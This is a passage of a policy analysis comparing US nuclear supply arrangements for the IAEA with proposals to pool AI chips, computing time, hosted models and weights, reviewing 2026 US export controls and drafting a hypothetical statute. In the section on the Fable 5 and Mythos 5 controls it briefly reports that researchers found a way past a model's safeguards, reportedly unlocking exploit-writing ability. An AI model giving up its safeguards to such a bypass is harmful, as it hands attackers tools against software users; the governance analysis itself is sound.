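The partnership would pool much more. Belfield says it would need chips, talent, data and energy, and suggests who could supply them. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have the companies that make chips and chipmaking machines. Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. But the computing clusters would be in the United States under American security, and he thinks the American government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others, as in the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The allies would therefore contribute assets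 without gaining custody of the pooled assets or the power to allocate them. In 1959 the United States gave the IAEA more control than this, since it kept no veto over which members received its first 5,070 kg of uranium-235.

Some writers want something closer to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 proposal for international control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that Emery-Xu and colleagues revive this idea. They acknowledge that states would have to give up a great deal of sovereignty and that the idea has no modern precedent. An international body with that control would presumably need the largest clusters, the models trained on them and the training methods. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", also in the review, is modelled on Atoms for Peace. Members of the proposed group would regulate their own frontier AI,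 share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members.

Participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 made a more modest proposal. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), they wanted governments, businesses and philanthropies to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Unlike most proposals for a global body, theirs specified an asset, though it apparently left open who would own the chips and who would allocate time on them.

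### Eight assets and six questions

Enriched uranium suited the arrangements of the 1950s because of a few practical properties, listed in the first row of the table. The other rows assess AI assets for the same properties.

| Asset | Can anyone count it? | Does use consume it? | Can the supplier keep it until asked? | Can the supplier get it back? | Can anyone check its use? | Who owns it now? |
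|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium, 1959 | Yes, by weight | Yes | Yes | What remains of it | Yes, by inspection | US government |
| Chips | Yes, one by one | No, but they date quickly | Yes, while losing value | Yes | Partly | Mostly large companies |
| Computing time | Yes, in chip-hours | Yes, and it also expires unused | Only by reserving capacity | No, but supply can stop | Partly, from the provider's records | Companies that run data centres, and some governments |
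| Access to a hosted model | Yes, by request | The computing time, but not the model | Yes, throughout | Access can end at once | Yes, by the host | AI companies |
| Model weights | Not the copies | No | Yes | No | Only on guarded machines | AI companies |
| Code and training methods | No | No | Yes | No | Hardly | AI companies |
| Data | Not the copies | No | Yes | No | Hardly | Companies, governments, publishers and individuals |
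| Staff | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, but what they taught remains | Partly | Nobody, though companies employ most of them |
| Money | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a pledge | What remains of it | Yes, by audit | Governments, companies and donors |

Apart from money, computing time and hosted access seem to fit the precedent best, though both have drawbacks that uranium did not. Model weights seem to fit poorly, and training methods may be even worse.

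### Chips

A chip is more like a research reactor than uranium, because the recipient uses it for years without consuming it. Chips are also easy to count. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identifier and recording every transfer in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies. Auditors could check a random sample of chips, and the last recorded holder of a missing chip would be accountable for it.

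Stored chips would lose much of their value before anyone needed them, because a new generation makes the last one outdated within years or even months. However, a government might agree to give up chips that it was about to replace. Belfield imagines his partnership selling or transferring its chips to licensed organisations in member states once it had finished training a model on them. The countries receiving such chips could reasonably complain that they always got the previous generation.

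Chips might also be easier to recover than a reactor, or at least easier to disable. Belfield describes chips that need a regularly renewed electronic certificate from another party and slow down or stop without it. Withholding the certificate would work like refusing the next load of reactor fuel. He also describes checking a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded challenge, since a chip moved far away would take longer to respond.

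Most hardware mechanisms for governing AI chips are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed twenty of them and found that those a treaty would need most, including enforcement built into the hardware and on-chip meters, were the least mature. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take eighteen months to four years to develop such features, and that enough chips would have them only after another four years. A pool set up sooner would have to rely on ordinary inspection and the recipient's assurances.

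### Computing time

With computing time, the chips never leave the supplier. A member would offer the use of machines in its own data centres, and the body would decide who got the hours. Members with different chips could add up their offers much as American officials added up contained uranium-235. If a member offers n chips for h hours each, and each chip runs s times as fast as an agreed reference chip, then its offer is

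Q = n × h × s

in reference chip-hours. The speed factor s has the same purpose as the percentage of enrichment. Belfield already sizes clusters in equivalents of the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. The factor is less exact than enrichment, however, because one chip may beat another at training models and lose to it at running them.

Ten thousand H100s would supply 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. Belfield puts the cost of building a cluster of that size at between $100 million and $1 billion. If the body used only a tenth of the hours, almost 79 million would be lost. A government that reserves computing time for a pool pays for it even if no one uses it. By contrast, holding uranium in reserve for the IAEA cost the United States very little because uranium can be stored.

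The supplier could use the machines for its own work and free them at short notice when the body asked. That would be cheaper, but the body would have the IAEA's old problem of a supplier that stalls. Demand for computing time rises for everyone at once, so the supplier would be most reluctant to release the machines when the body most needed them.

A legal ceiling in chip-hours would also become outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continued for six years, the same allowance could train a model that would have needed a thousand times as much computing power at the start. The largest training runs have also grown, with their computing requirements doubling about every six months according to Ansari, or sixteenfold every two years. A fixed ceiling would therefore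 become too small for anyone trying to keep up with the leading companies, while letting recipients do increasingly dangerous things. The IAEA's fixed ceiling caused fewer problems, partly because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not fall every year.

Checking what recipients do with the time is easier. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. In cooperative settings, software that reads such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. One company's records do not show what the same customer is doing elsewhere. They also show the size and kind of a job better than its purpose, so a pool would still need rules about whom it served.

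A cluster can also produce something that outlasts the supply, as a reactor produces plutonium. A state that uses its computing time to train a model could keep the model after the supplier cut off access. A supply agreement for computing time would therefore need a clause like the 1980 annex's clause on later generations of material. It would cover models trained with the supplied computing time, and probably models trained on those models' output. Such a clause would be easy to write, but inspectors would find copies of a file much harder to track than batches of plutonium.

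### Access to a hosted model

When a company hosts a model, it keeps the model on its own machines and users send requests over the internet. Belfield suggests that his partnership could serve users in all its member states this way, which would lower the risk of theft and misuse. A hosted model is the easiest asset for a supplier to control, because the host can count and record every request, refuse a request, or close the user's account.

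Hosted access makes the recipient dependent on the supplier, which would not suit a country that wants some political distance from its supplier, as Mexico did. A reactor with fuel in its core can run until the next refuelling, but a host can cut off access to a model whenever it decides to. The host can also read the requests unless something prevents it, and a government may not want a foreign company to see its tax files or medical records. An international body could reduce the dependence by signing a contract that required the supplier to serve any member the body named. The body would then decide who got access while the company kept title and custody, as the 1959 agreement arranged for uranium in American stores.

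Such a promise is hard to get. Under the UN Charter, members were supposed to make armed forces available to the Security Council when it called for them, on terms set out in special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one (Chesterman 2025, *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law). The IAEA had three supply agreements within two years of its founding, which may be because uranium for research reactors was a small commitment. States might see guaranteeing access to the strongest AI models as a larger commitment, closer to promising troops.

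Hosted access also exposes a model to some copying, because users can collect its answers and train another model to imitate it. Ho and colleagues note that companies restrict access partly for this reason, and that the restrictions can prevent people from developing socially useful applications. A body would have to choose between deep access, which helps researchers but makes imitation easier, and shallow access, which may not be worth an international agreement.

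### Model weights

Belfield also considers sending the weights themselves to licensed companies or public agencies in each member state, which could adapt the model and serve local users. He compares this with a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations under IAEA supervision. The distribution is similar, but inspectors could not account for weights as they do for uranium. They can detect missing uranium by checking stocks against records, but copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged. Belfield accepts that the licensed organisations would need monitoring to stop copying and some kinds of further training that could make a model dangerous. The monitors would have to prevent copying because they might never detect it and could not reverse it.

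Each new recipient is another place from which the weights could leak. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of twenty licensed hosts has an independent 2% chance of losing a copy in any year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

in one year, and about 87% over five. Uranium thefts would add up in the same way, but each thief would have only what he stole, whereas one copy of the weights is as good as the original. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Protection against states starts at the fourth.

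Weights are a bad fit mainly when their owner wants to keep them secret. If a company has already published a model's weights, a pool can distribute them freely because they can no longer be recalled. Older secret models may be a middle case. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. A supplier could wait until a model had little commercial value before contributing it, but a model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous after better models appear.

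An international body could also keep model weights on its own guarded machines and offer members hosted access. It would then have custody of the weights, whereas the IAEA rarely had custody of the nuclear material it supplied until it opened its uranium bank. Members would have more independence than if they used a company's service, but the owner of the weights would have to trust an international staff with something that one person could carry away.

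### Code, methods, data, staff and money

Training methods are arguably a worse fit than weights. People can use a model while its weights stay inside a locked machine, but they have to understand a method to use it, and then they can take it anywhere. A method also lets its holder train new models, whereas weights alone provide one model and whatever can be adapted from it. This is close to the difference between enrichment technology, which the United States withheld by default, and reactor fuel. However, a state without a large cluster can do little with methods, but it can run stolen weights on far fewer chips than it took to train them. Weights are therefore more dangerous than methods in the hands of a state or group with little computing power, but less dangerous in the hands of one with a lot.

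Some methods would be worth sharing, especially techniques for testing models and making them safer. Hatz discusses a study by Ding of American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing the more complex techniques required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A drafter could follow the American practice of the 1950s by making published and safety-related methods freely available and requiring specific permission for the rest.

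Data varies more than the other assets. Government institutes that test AI already have reasons to exchange some kinds, such as collections of dangerous model answers, which need the same protection as other secrets. Ordinary training text is less sensitive, but it belongs to thousands of owners, including newspapers and citizens, and a state would need their consent or a law to contribute it. Data may still be the asset that poorer members are best placed to contribute. Ho and colleagues warn that commercial models may lack the languages and values of the societies that could benefit most, and those societies have texts and records that would help. Belfield mentions a possible deal along these lines, by analogy with agreements under which companies share benefits with the countries whose genetic resources they use.

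Staff can work at an international body and then return home, as American scientists did under the 1957 Act, but few of the relevant experts work for governments. Chesterman reports that about 70% of new doctoral graduates in AI now join companies, compared with about 20% two decades ago. Ho and colleagues argue that taking safety researchers away from leading companies might do more harm than good. Security rules would also make recruitment harder, because the strictest facilities may admit only citizens with clearances, which is hard to reconcile with an international staff.

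Money meets nearly every test, and governments have plenty of it. It paid for the IAEA's uranium bank, and it would let an AI body buy computing time and hosted access on the market without any government handing over chips. But the body could buy only if suppliers had capacity left and were willing to sell it. Belfield expects companies to have already ordered the leading generation of chips while governments are still planning, so he suggests that his proposed partnership commit to buying the next generation. A useful contribution might therefore combine money with a reserved right to buy at the published price. Congress gave the IAEA roughly this in 1957, and few countries found the offer attractive, although chips are scarcer now than reactor fuel was then.

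### Objections to the comparison

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have usually been thinking of the agency's inspectors, so some of their objections are weaker when applied to a body that supplies AI assets, and others are stronger.

One objection is that states do not agree about how dangerous AI is. By 1957 governments had seen what a nuclear weapon could do, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about future AI. Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each new model will provide more evidence. The first claim seems true, but the agreement it describes is limited, since governments that agree that AI is dangerous may still disagree about which uses to forbid. A supply arrangement needs less agreement than a ban, because the supplier can set its conditions and the recipient can accept them or look for another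 supplier. The American agreements of the 1950s went ahead while India and the Soviet Union were still disputing safeguards.

Critics also object that software is intangible. Chesterman contrasts nuclear energy, which relies on a defined set of techniques and specific, unevenly distributed materials, with AI, whose uses are very broad and hard to contain. Belfield concedes the point for trained models but not for training. He projected in 2024 that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. He also notes that the controlled goods on the nuclear suppliers' list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This is a good reply, and it matches the table, in which the physical assets do much better than the files. But it depends on frontier training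 continuing to need enormous clusters in one place. Belfield says his proposals would lose much of their force if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that.

Belfield answers the charge that the IAEA failed by saying that most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and detecting violations. Even if he is right, this defends its work as an inspector rather than as a supplier. The agency supplied very little, and the same could happen to an AI body that offered the same terms as companies but with more paperwork. Anyone who wants to use the IAEA as a model for supply has to explain why countries would use the pool. This is easier to explain for the regional GPU pools than for most, because they are meant for countries that cannot get enough computing power in other ways.

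Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (October 2026) reported the objection that AI spreads too easily. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy said an AI equivalent of the IAEA was unlikely. He thought verification was practically impossible because advanced work may be secret, the technology has a great many users, and developers can build it into many other systems. He was speaking of a comprehensive ban, which would require monitoring everyone, whereas a supply body would have to monitor only what it supplied.

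If good models spread quickly without a supply body, countries will have no need to accept its conditions. Chips are probably still scarce enough to attract customers to a pool, but Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is ending, and that it may end at about the time the necessary hardware controls are ready. He also thinks the controls need not be unbreakable, as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with the IAEA's safeguards.

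Chesterman points out that international organisations are often badly suited, and sometimes opposed, to dealing directly with private companies, a problem that had no real equivalent in the 1950s. In 2022, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked. Ho and colleagues would avoid this problem with a public-private partnership like Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies. Such a partnership works for products that companies want to sell, including hosted access and computing time, but it would not persuade a company to part with its most valuable model weights.

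Hatz defends such comparisons more generally, arguing that they can be useful even if the two cases are very different, because finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This is fair, though it supports studying the precedent more than copying it. The American rules on used fuel, for instance, do not help in writing rules on model weights, but they show which protections a drafter would have to replace.

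### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments had made little progress towards a supply body by the end of 2026. Chesterman wrote in 2025 that there was no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, asked only for a proposal for a coordinating office and did not mention an agency.

At the Barbados summit on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that a starting point could be agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks,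 according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He mentioned nuclear energy as a technology that people trust because governments held its makers to account.

His proposals on access were smaller. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he had proposed a global fund for building AI capacity, and that a UN-supported network for the same purpose had 27 centres in five regions. Together with the regional GPU pools, these would supply money, training and basic computing power, but not frontier models. The owners of those models were debating the pace of development rather than access. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead,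 and that the agreement President Trump reached with technology companies in September concentrated on self-regulation.

The membership of any new body was also unsettled. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) describes the framework Guterres wanted as globally inclusive. In 2024 Belfield thought an international AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American chip export controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. The IAEA included both the United States and the Soviet Union from the start, but it did not ask either of them for anything the other could have copied.

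## What US law allows now, and what a statute would need

Congress has not written a law for supplying AI assets to an international body, and the Atomic Energy Act does not authorize it. Section 124 ("International atomic pool") covers only cooperation in "the nonmilitary applications of atomic energy". Section 121 ("Effect of international arrangements") lets an international arrangement override only conflicting provisions of the Act. An official who wanted to help an AI body in late 2026 would have to rely on general foreign aid laws. Those laws cover what the government owns, buys or receives as a gift, but companies own most of what an AI body would want. The official would also have to comply with export controls, which changed repeatedly between June and November 2026.

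### Selling and giving under the foreign aid laws

The most useful general law is section 607 of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, found in the U.S. Code's *Retention and use of certain items and funds*. It allows any federal agency to supply "services and commodities" to an international organisation that pays in advance or reimburses the agency. The president must first determine that supplying them would further the purposes of the Act's part on development aid. A presidential order, reproduced on CustomsMobile, delegates that decision to the secretary of state and the head of the US Agency for International Development.

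Time on a federal supercomputer is a service, so section 607 seems to cover it. The Energy Department could run a crop or flood model for an AI body on one of its machines and send an invoice. A regional pool for developing countries, like the one proposed in Barbados, would easily meet the section's development condition, but an international laboratory for frontier AI in a rich country probably would not. The body would also normally have to pay within 180 days of the end of the fiscal year in which it used the machine. Agencies can allow up to three years, with interest, but Congress limited the funds for such credit to $1 million a year. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour for one advanced chip, that would finance 500,000 chip-hours, or about 57 chips running for a year.

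Section 607 covers sales but not gifts. Section 301 of the same Act, which OpenJurist reproduces, lets the president make voluntary contributions to international organisations "on a grant basis" and choose the terms. The most obvious contribution is money, which an AI body could spend on computing time from companies, as the IAEA spent donated money on uranium for its fuel bank. It is less clear whether a grant could consist of hours on a federal machine. Section 635 lets the president make contracts and other transactions with international organisations, according to the U.S. Code, and accept gifts of property and services for the Act's purposes, according to OpenJurist's *22 USC 2395*. An American cloud company could therefore give the government computing time for use in an aid programme run by an AI body.

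Other laws limit contributions of money. The U.S. Code, as reproduced on FedLexGraph, requires the State Department's consent to any financial contribution to an organisation the United States belongs to. For some organisations, American representatives may not commit the United States to more than a third of the budget. This limit covers appropriated funds, so it probably would not apply to computing time on machines an agency already owned. Congress never set such a limit on the American share of the IAEA's uranium pool.

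Model weights are harder to supply, even if they count as a service or a commodity. Federal scientists have trained some models themselves, and an agency could probably supply those if the export rules allowed it. But if an agency runs a company's model under licence, the licence will normally forbid it to pass on the weights. If officials disclose them anyway while providing aid, the owner's only remedy under section 606 of the Foreign Assistance Act, unless the government settles the claim, is to sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation" within six years. Section 606 does not authorise the disclosure, and federal law separately makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. A company that expected an agency to disclose its weights without permission would stop supplying them to the government.

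Staff are the easiest asset to lend under present law. An agency that sells its employees' services under section 607 can hire contractors to replace them. The job protection that Congress created in 1957 covered only IAEA recruits, but a 1958 law, which Congress has since broadened, lets federal agencies lend employees for up to five years to any international organisation in which the United States takes part. The 1958 law does not cover most of the experts an AI body would most want, because they work for companies.

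### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using a particular AI model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known case. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Fable 5 to the public. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, available only to selected customers.

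On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that in the letter Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards, which reportedly gave access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched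 off both models for everyone.

Lutnick relaxed the control two weeks later, in a letter of 26 June quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations named in an annex, and let their foreign employees and Anthropic's use the model. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he withdrew the controls on both models the following week. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government.

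The department relied on two powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Its regulations also allow its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military's intelligence service. Mayer Brown questions whether either power extends this far. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreigner. The regulations also define controlled technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item.

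Mayer Brown's objection about remote use matters most for an AI body, because hosted access is one of the assets best suited to pooling. In advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. The opinions are good evidence of how BIS had read its own rules, but the bill is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes write a law to settle a doubt. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but a court may now find the case moot.

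Congress learned of the decision after it took effect. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's process of interagency review and public notice, whether rival models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to lift the control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Under the Atomic Energy Act, Congress sees an agreement for cooperation before it takes effect. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the advance review applies to starting supply, and the executive could also stop nuclear exports quickly.

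An international AI body that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access on 12 June, because most of its staff would have been foreign nationals, and would have had no right to get it back. Commerce could have added the body to the annex of approved organisations, much as the Energy Department lists the IAEA among the destinations for ordinary reactor technology, but it could have removed the body just as easily.

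### Britain's early access

The government also influenced access to new models without requiring a licence. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Later in the year Washington asked American companies not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1.

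The Trump administration reversed the decision in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Reuters, 2026) describes the original measure as a request to developers and attributes news of the reversal to the Telegraph. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit, describes a stricter policy that required companies to get White House approval first. It also reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the change on 12 October. The reversal is therefore well established, but it is unclear whether the companies had a legal duty to comply with the original measure. After the events of June, they had good reason to comply even if it was only a request.

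Narayan was confident the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he told Bloomberg that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain had a minister lobbying for it and a long history of sharing secrets with the United States. An informal arrangement would be riskier for an AI body that included governments Washington distrusted.

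### Renting chips abroad

BIS (2026) announced a rule extending its controls to computing time, to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in a third country. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the rule, which measures a chip's computing capacity in total processing performance (TPP). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this is the capacity of about 750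 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre that already has the chips can also need authorisation if it later takes on such a customer.

This rule would soon affect an AI body. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it also covers customers who train or provide models for companies in the restricted countries, so a body could not avoid it by acting as an intermediary between the data centre and the company. Besides China, the restricted countries include Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Lebanon, which a pool meant for poorer countries might well want to serve. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient is based in the United States, so a regional pool in Brazil would probably need a licence.

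This rule seems to have a stronger legal basis than the June letter. BIS already controlled the chips, and the rule sets conditions on what their holders do with them, so BIS does not have to claim that using a computer remotely is an export.

### A draft statute

American officials therefore have several ways to stop an AI transfer, but no law lets them promise a specific amount of computing time to an international body. The draft below is a hypothetical statute modelled on the nuclear laws. It assumes that states have created an AI body by treaty, that the United States has joined, and that the body allocates computing time to its members' projects.

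1. **Unit.** A computing unit is one hour's use of hardware rated at 16,000 TPP, or the equivalent on faster or slower hardware.
2. **Source.** The energy secretary may supply units from federal machines, or buy them from companies under contracts of up to five years.
3. **Ceiling.** The secretary may supply a fixed number of units a year, and must match other members' offers up to a stated limit. No project may use more than 12 million TPP at once without the president's approval.
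4. **Price.** The body pays the secretary's published price, with a small free allowance for safety and medical research.
5. **Finding.** The president must determine in writing that the agreement with the body will promote the common defence and not put it at unreasonable risk.
6. **Waiting period.** The agreement, and any later increase in the ceiling, must lie before Congress for sixty days of session. Congress can stop it by joint resolution.
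7. **Peaceful use.** The body and each recipient promise not to use the units for weapons, military intelligence or attacks on computer systems.
8. **Onward transfer.** A recipient needs American consent to resell units, or to pass on a model trained with them or with that model's output.
9. **Shut-off.** The United States may stop supplying a recipient that breaks its promises. It must give written reasons and refund the unused units.
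10. **Exit.** If the Senate refuses consent to an amendment of the body's charter and notifies the president, the authority to take part and the authority to supply both end. Existing projects may continue for six months.
11. **Export licences.** Supply under the Act needs no separate licence. The commerce secretary may suspend it for thirty days in an emergency, and only the president may extend the suspension, with reasons to Congress.

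The unit comes from the November rule, since 12 million TPP divided by 750 chips is 16,000 TPP per chip. Using the same measure as the export controls would spare officials a second set of conversions. The draft could underestimate some machines because TPP measures a chip's speed but not its memory or its connections to other chips, which matter a great deal when many chips train one model together.

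The third clause limits both the total and the amount in use at once. If useful models came to need larger clusters, the limit on cluster size might fail, as Lawrence Hafstad's 1954 limit on the quantity of uranium did. The president's power to approve exceptions is meant to reduce this risk, although frequent exceptions would make the limit meaningless.

The source clause is the largest change from the 1950s. The AEC could offer uranium from a stockpile that the weapons programme had already paid for, but the energy secretary would need new money for most of the units, and a five-year contract would be of little use unless Congress funded it in advance. The Atomic Energy Act lets the government requisition nuclear material. The draft includes no similar power because companies sell computing time willingly, and the threat of requisition would encourage them to build elsewhere.

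The draft requires the finding and the waiting period once, for the agreement as a whole. If each project needed sixty days of congressional session, members would wait several months for machines that lose value quickly. Reviewing individual models would not work well for the same reason, since Anthropic moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 within about four months. The draft uses a joint resolution because the concurrent resolution in section 54 of the Atomic Energy Act probably became useless after the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision.

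The peaceful-use clause lists forbidden purposes because the drafters of the IAEA Statute never defined "military purpose", and AI has even more uses that are partly military. The list does not solve the problem India raised in 1956, since a government that received computing hours for its hospitals could move its own chips to weapons research. Congress could follow the 1980 rule on inspecting all of a recipient's nuclear activities and require a recipient of computing units to report every large cluster on its territory. However, some governments would refuse, and those would be the ones most worth checking.

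The exit clause covers the authority to supply, which the 1957 Participation Act left out. A drafter might also want to provide for a body that changes its behaviour without amending its charter. The 1957 Act's annual report to Congress would help with that, and the shut-off clause would stop supply to a particular recipient.

The eleventh and last clause would cause the most argument. In 1954 Congress put the ban on exporting uranium and the exception to it in the same law. An AI statute would be separate from export control law, and without this clause the commerce secretary could cancel the supply by letter. Officials would reasonably object that they might need to act within hours if someone found a dangerous flaw, as reportedly happened in June. The draft therefore allows an immediate suspension but makes it hard to prolong quietly. Anthropic asked for something similar when it responded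 to the June letter, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. The company had an obvious interest in such a process, but the four House members raised much the same concerns.

### One year under the draft

All the numbers in this example except the TPP threshold are invented. Congress sets the fixed part of the ceiling at 50 million units a year, limits matching to another 50 million, and allows 2 million units free. The published price is $2 a unit.

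Two other members make offers. Country A offers 1,000 new chips, each twice as fast as the reference chip, for 5,000 hours:

1,000 × 5,000 × 2 = 10 million units

Country B offers 4,000 older chips at half the reference speed for the same time:

4,000 × 5,000 × 0.5 = 10 million units

The United States must match the other members' total of 20 million units, so it supplies up to 70 million, about 78% of the 90 million in the pool. That takes about 8,000 reference chips running all year, and buying the time at the published price would cost $140 million. If the other members had offered 200 million units, the American total would have stopped at 100 million. Without the limit on matching, a large foreign offer could have committed the Treasury to a sum that Congress had never considered. The 1957 law avoided this risk by making the match optional.

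Country C then asks for 6 million units to train a medical model, and the body approves the project. At $2 a unit, C pays $12 million. The cluster limit allows C to use 750 reference chips at once, so the work takes

6,000,000 / 750 = 8,000 hours

or about eleven months. With 10,000 chips, C could have finished in 25 days. The slower schedule gives the supplier more time to notice a problem, but C's researchers will find it a serious handicap, and many would rather pay a company for a faster run.

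After C has used 2 million units, inspectors find that it is also training a system for attacking computer networks. The United States stops the supply and refunds $8 million for the remaining 4 million units. The U.S. Code's *Foreign distribution of special nuclear material* contains a rough equivalent of this refund. It let the AEC agree to buy back unused uranium from a foreign customer for no more than the AEC's selling price. But C still has the partly trained medical model and can finish it on its own machines. The onward-transfer clause still applies to that model, though the main penalty for breaking it would be refusing C any more units.

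Now suppose that members use only 21 million of the 70 million American units in the year, or 30%. This is still a far larger share than IAEA members ever drew from the American uranium offer. They pay for 19 million and receive 2 million free, so the government earns $38 million. It resells half of the idle units to other customers for $1 each and earns another $24.5 million. The net cost is

$140m − $38m − $24.5m = $77.5m

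and almost all of that pays for hours that members did not use. Since computing time cannot be stored like uranium, a better rule might tie each year's reserve to the previous year's use. If the reserve were 25% above past use, it would fall to about 26 million units in the second year. The drawback is that a pool that started slowly would stay small, and members planning a large project could not count on it.

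### Where the draft fails for model weights

Congress could not extend the draft to model weights simply by adding them to the first clause, because several clauses depend on the recipient using up what it receives and having to come back for more.

| Clause | What goes wrong for weights | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and ceiling | One copy is enough for every purpose | Limit the computing units spent answering members' requests |
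| Purchase | The owner may refuse to sell at any reasonable price | Buy access, with the company as a party to the contract |
| Matching | Two models do not add up to a larger one | Match contributions of money or computing time |
| Presidential finding | The president cannot reverse a mistake | Judge the risk as if the weights would become public |
| Onward transfer | The supplier may never learn of a copy | Allow no downloads, and have the host check who the users are |
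| Shut-off | The recipient can keep running its copy | The host closes the account |
| Exit | The body keeps what it has | Access ends after a period of notice |

Most of the replacements keep the model on the supplier's machines and let the body decide which members may use it. A host can also offer different users different versions. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government's annex of trusted organisations determined who could use the less restricted one. An AI statute could set this up in advance, with a safeguarded version for all members and a less restricted one for people who defend hospitals or power grids against attack.

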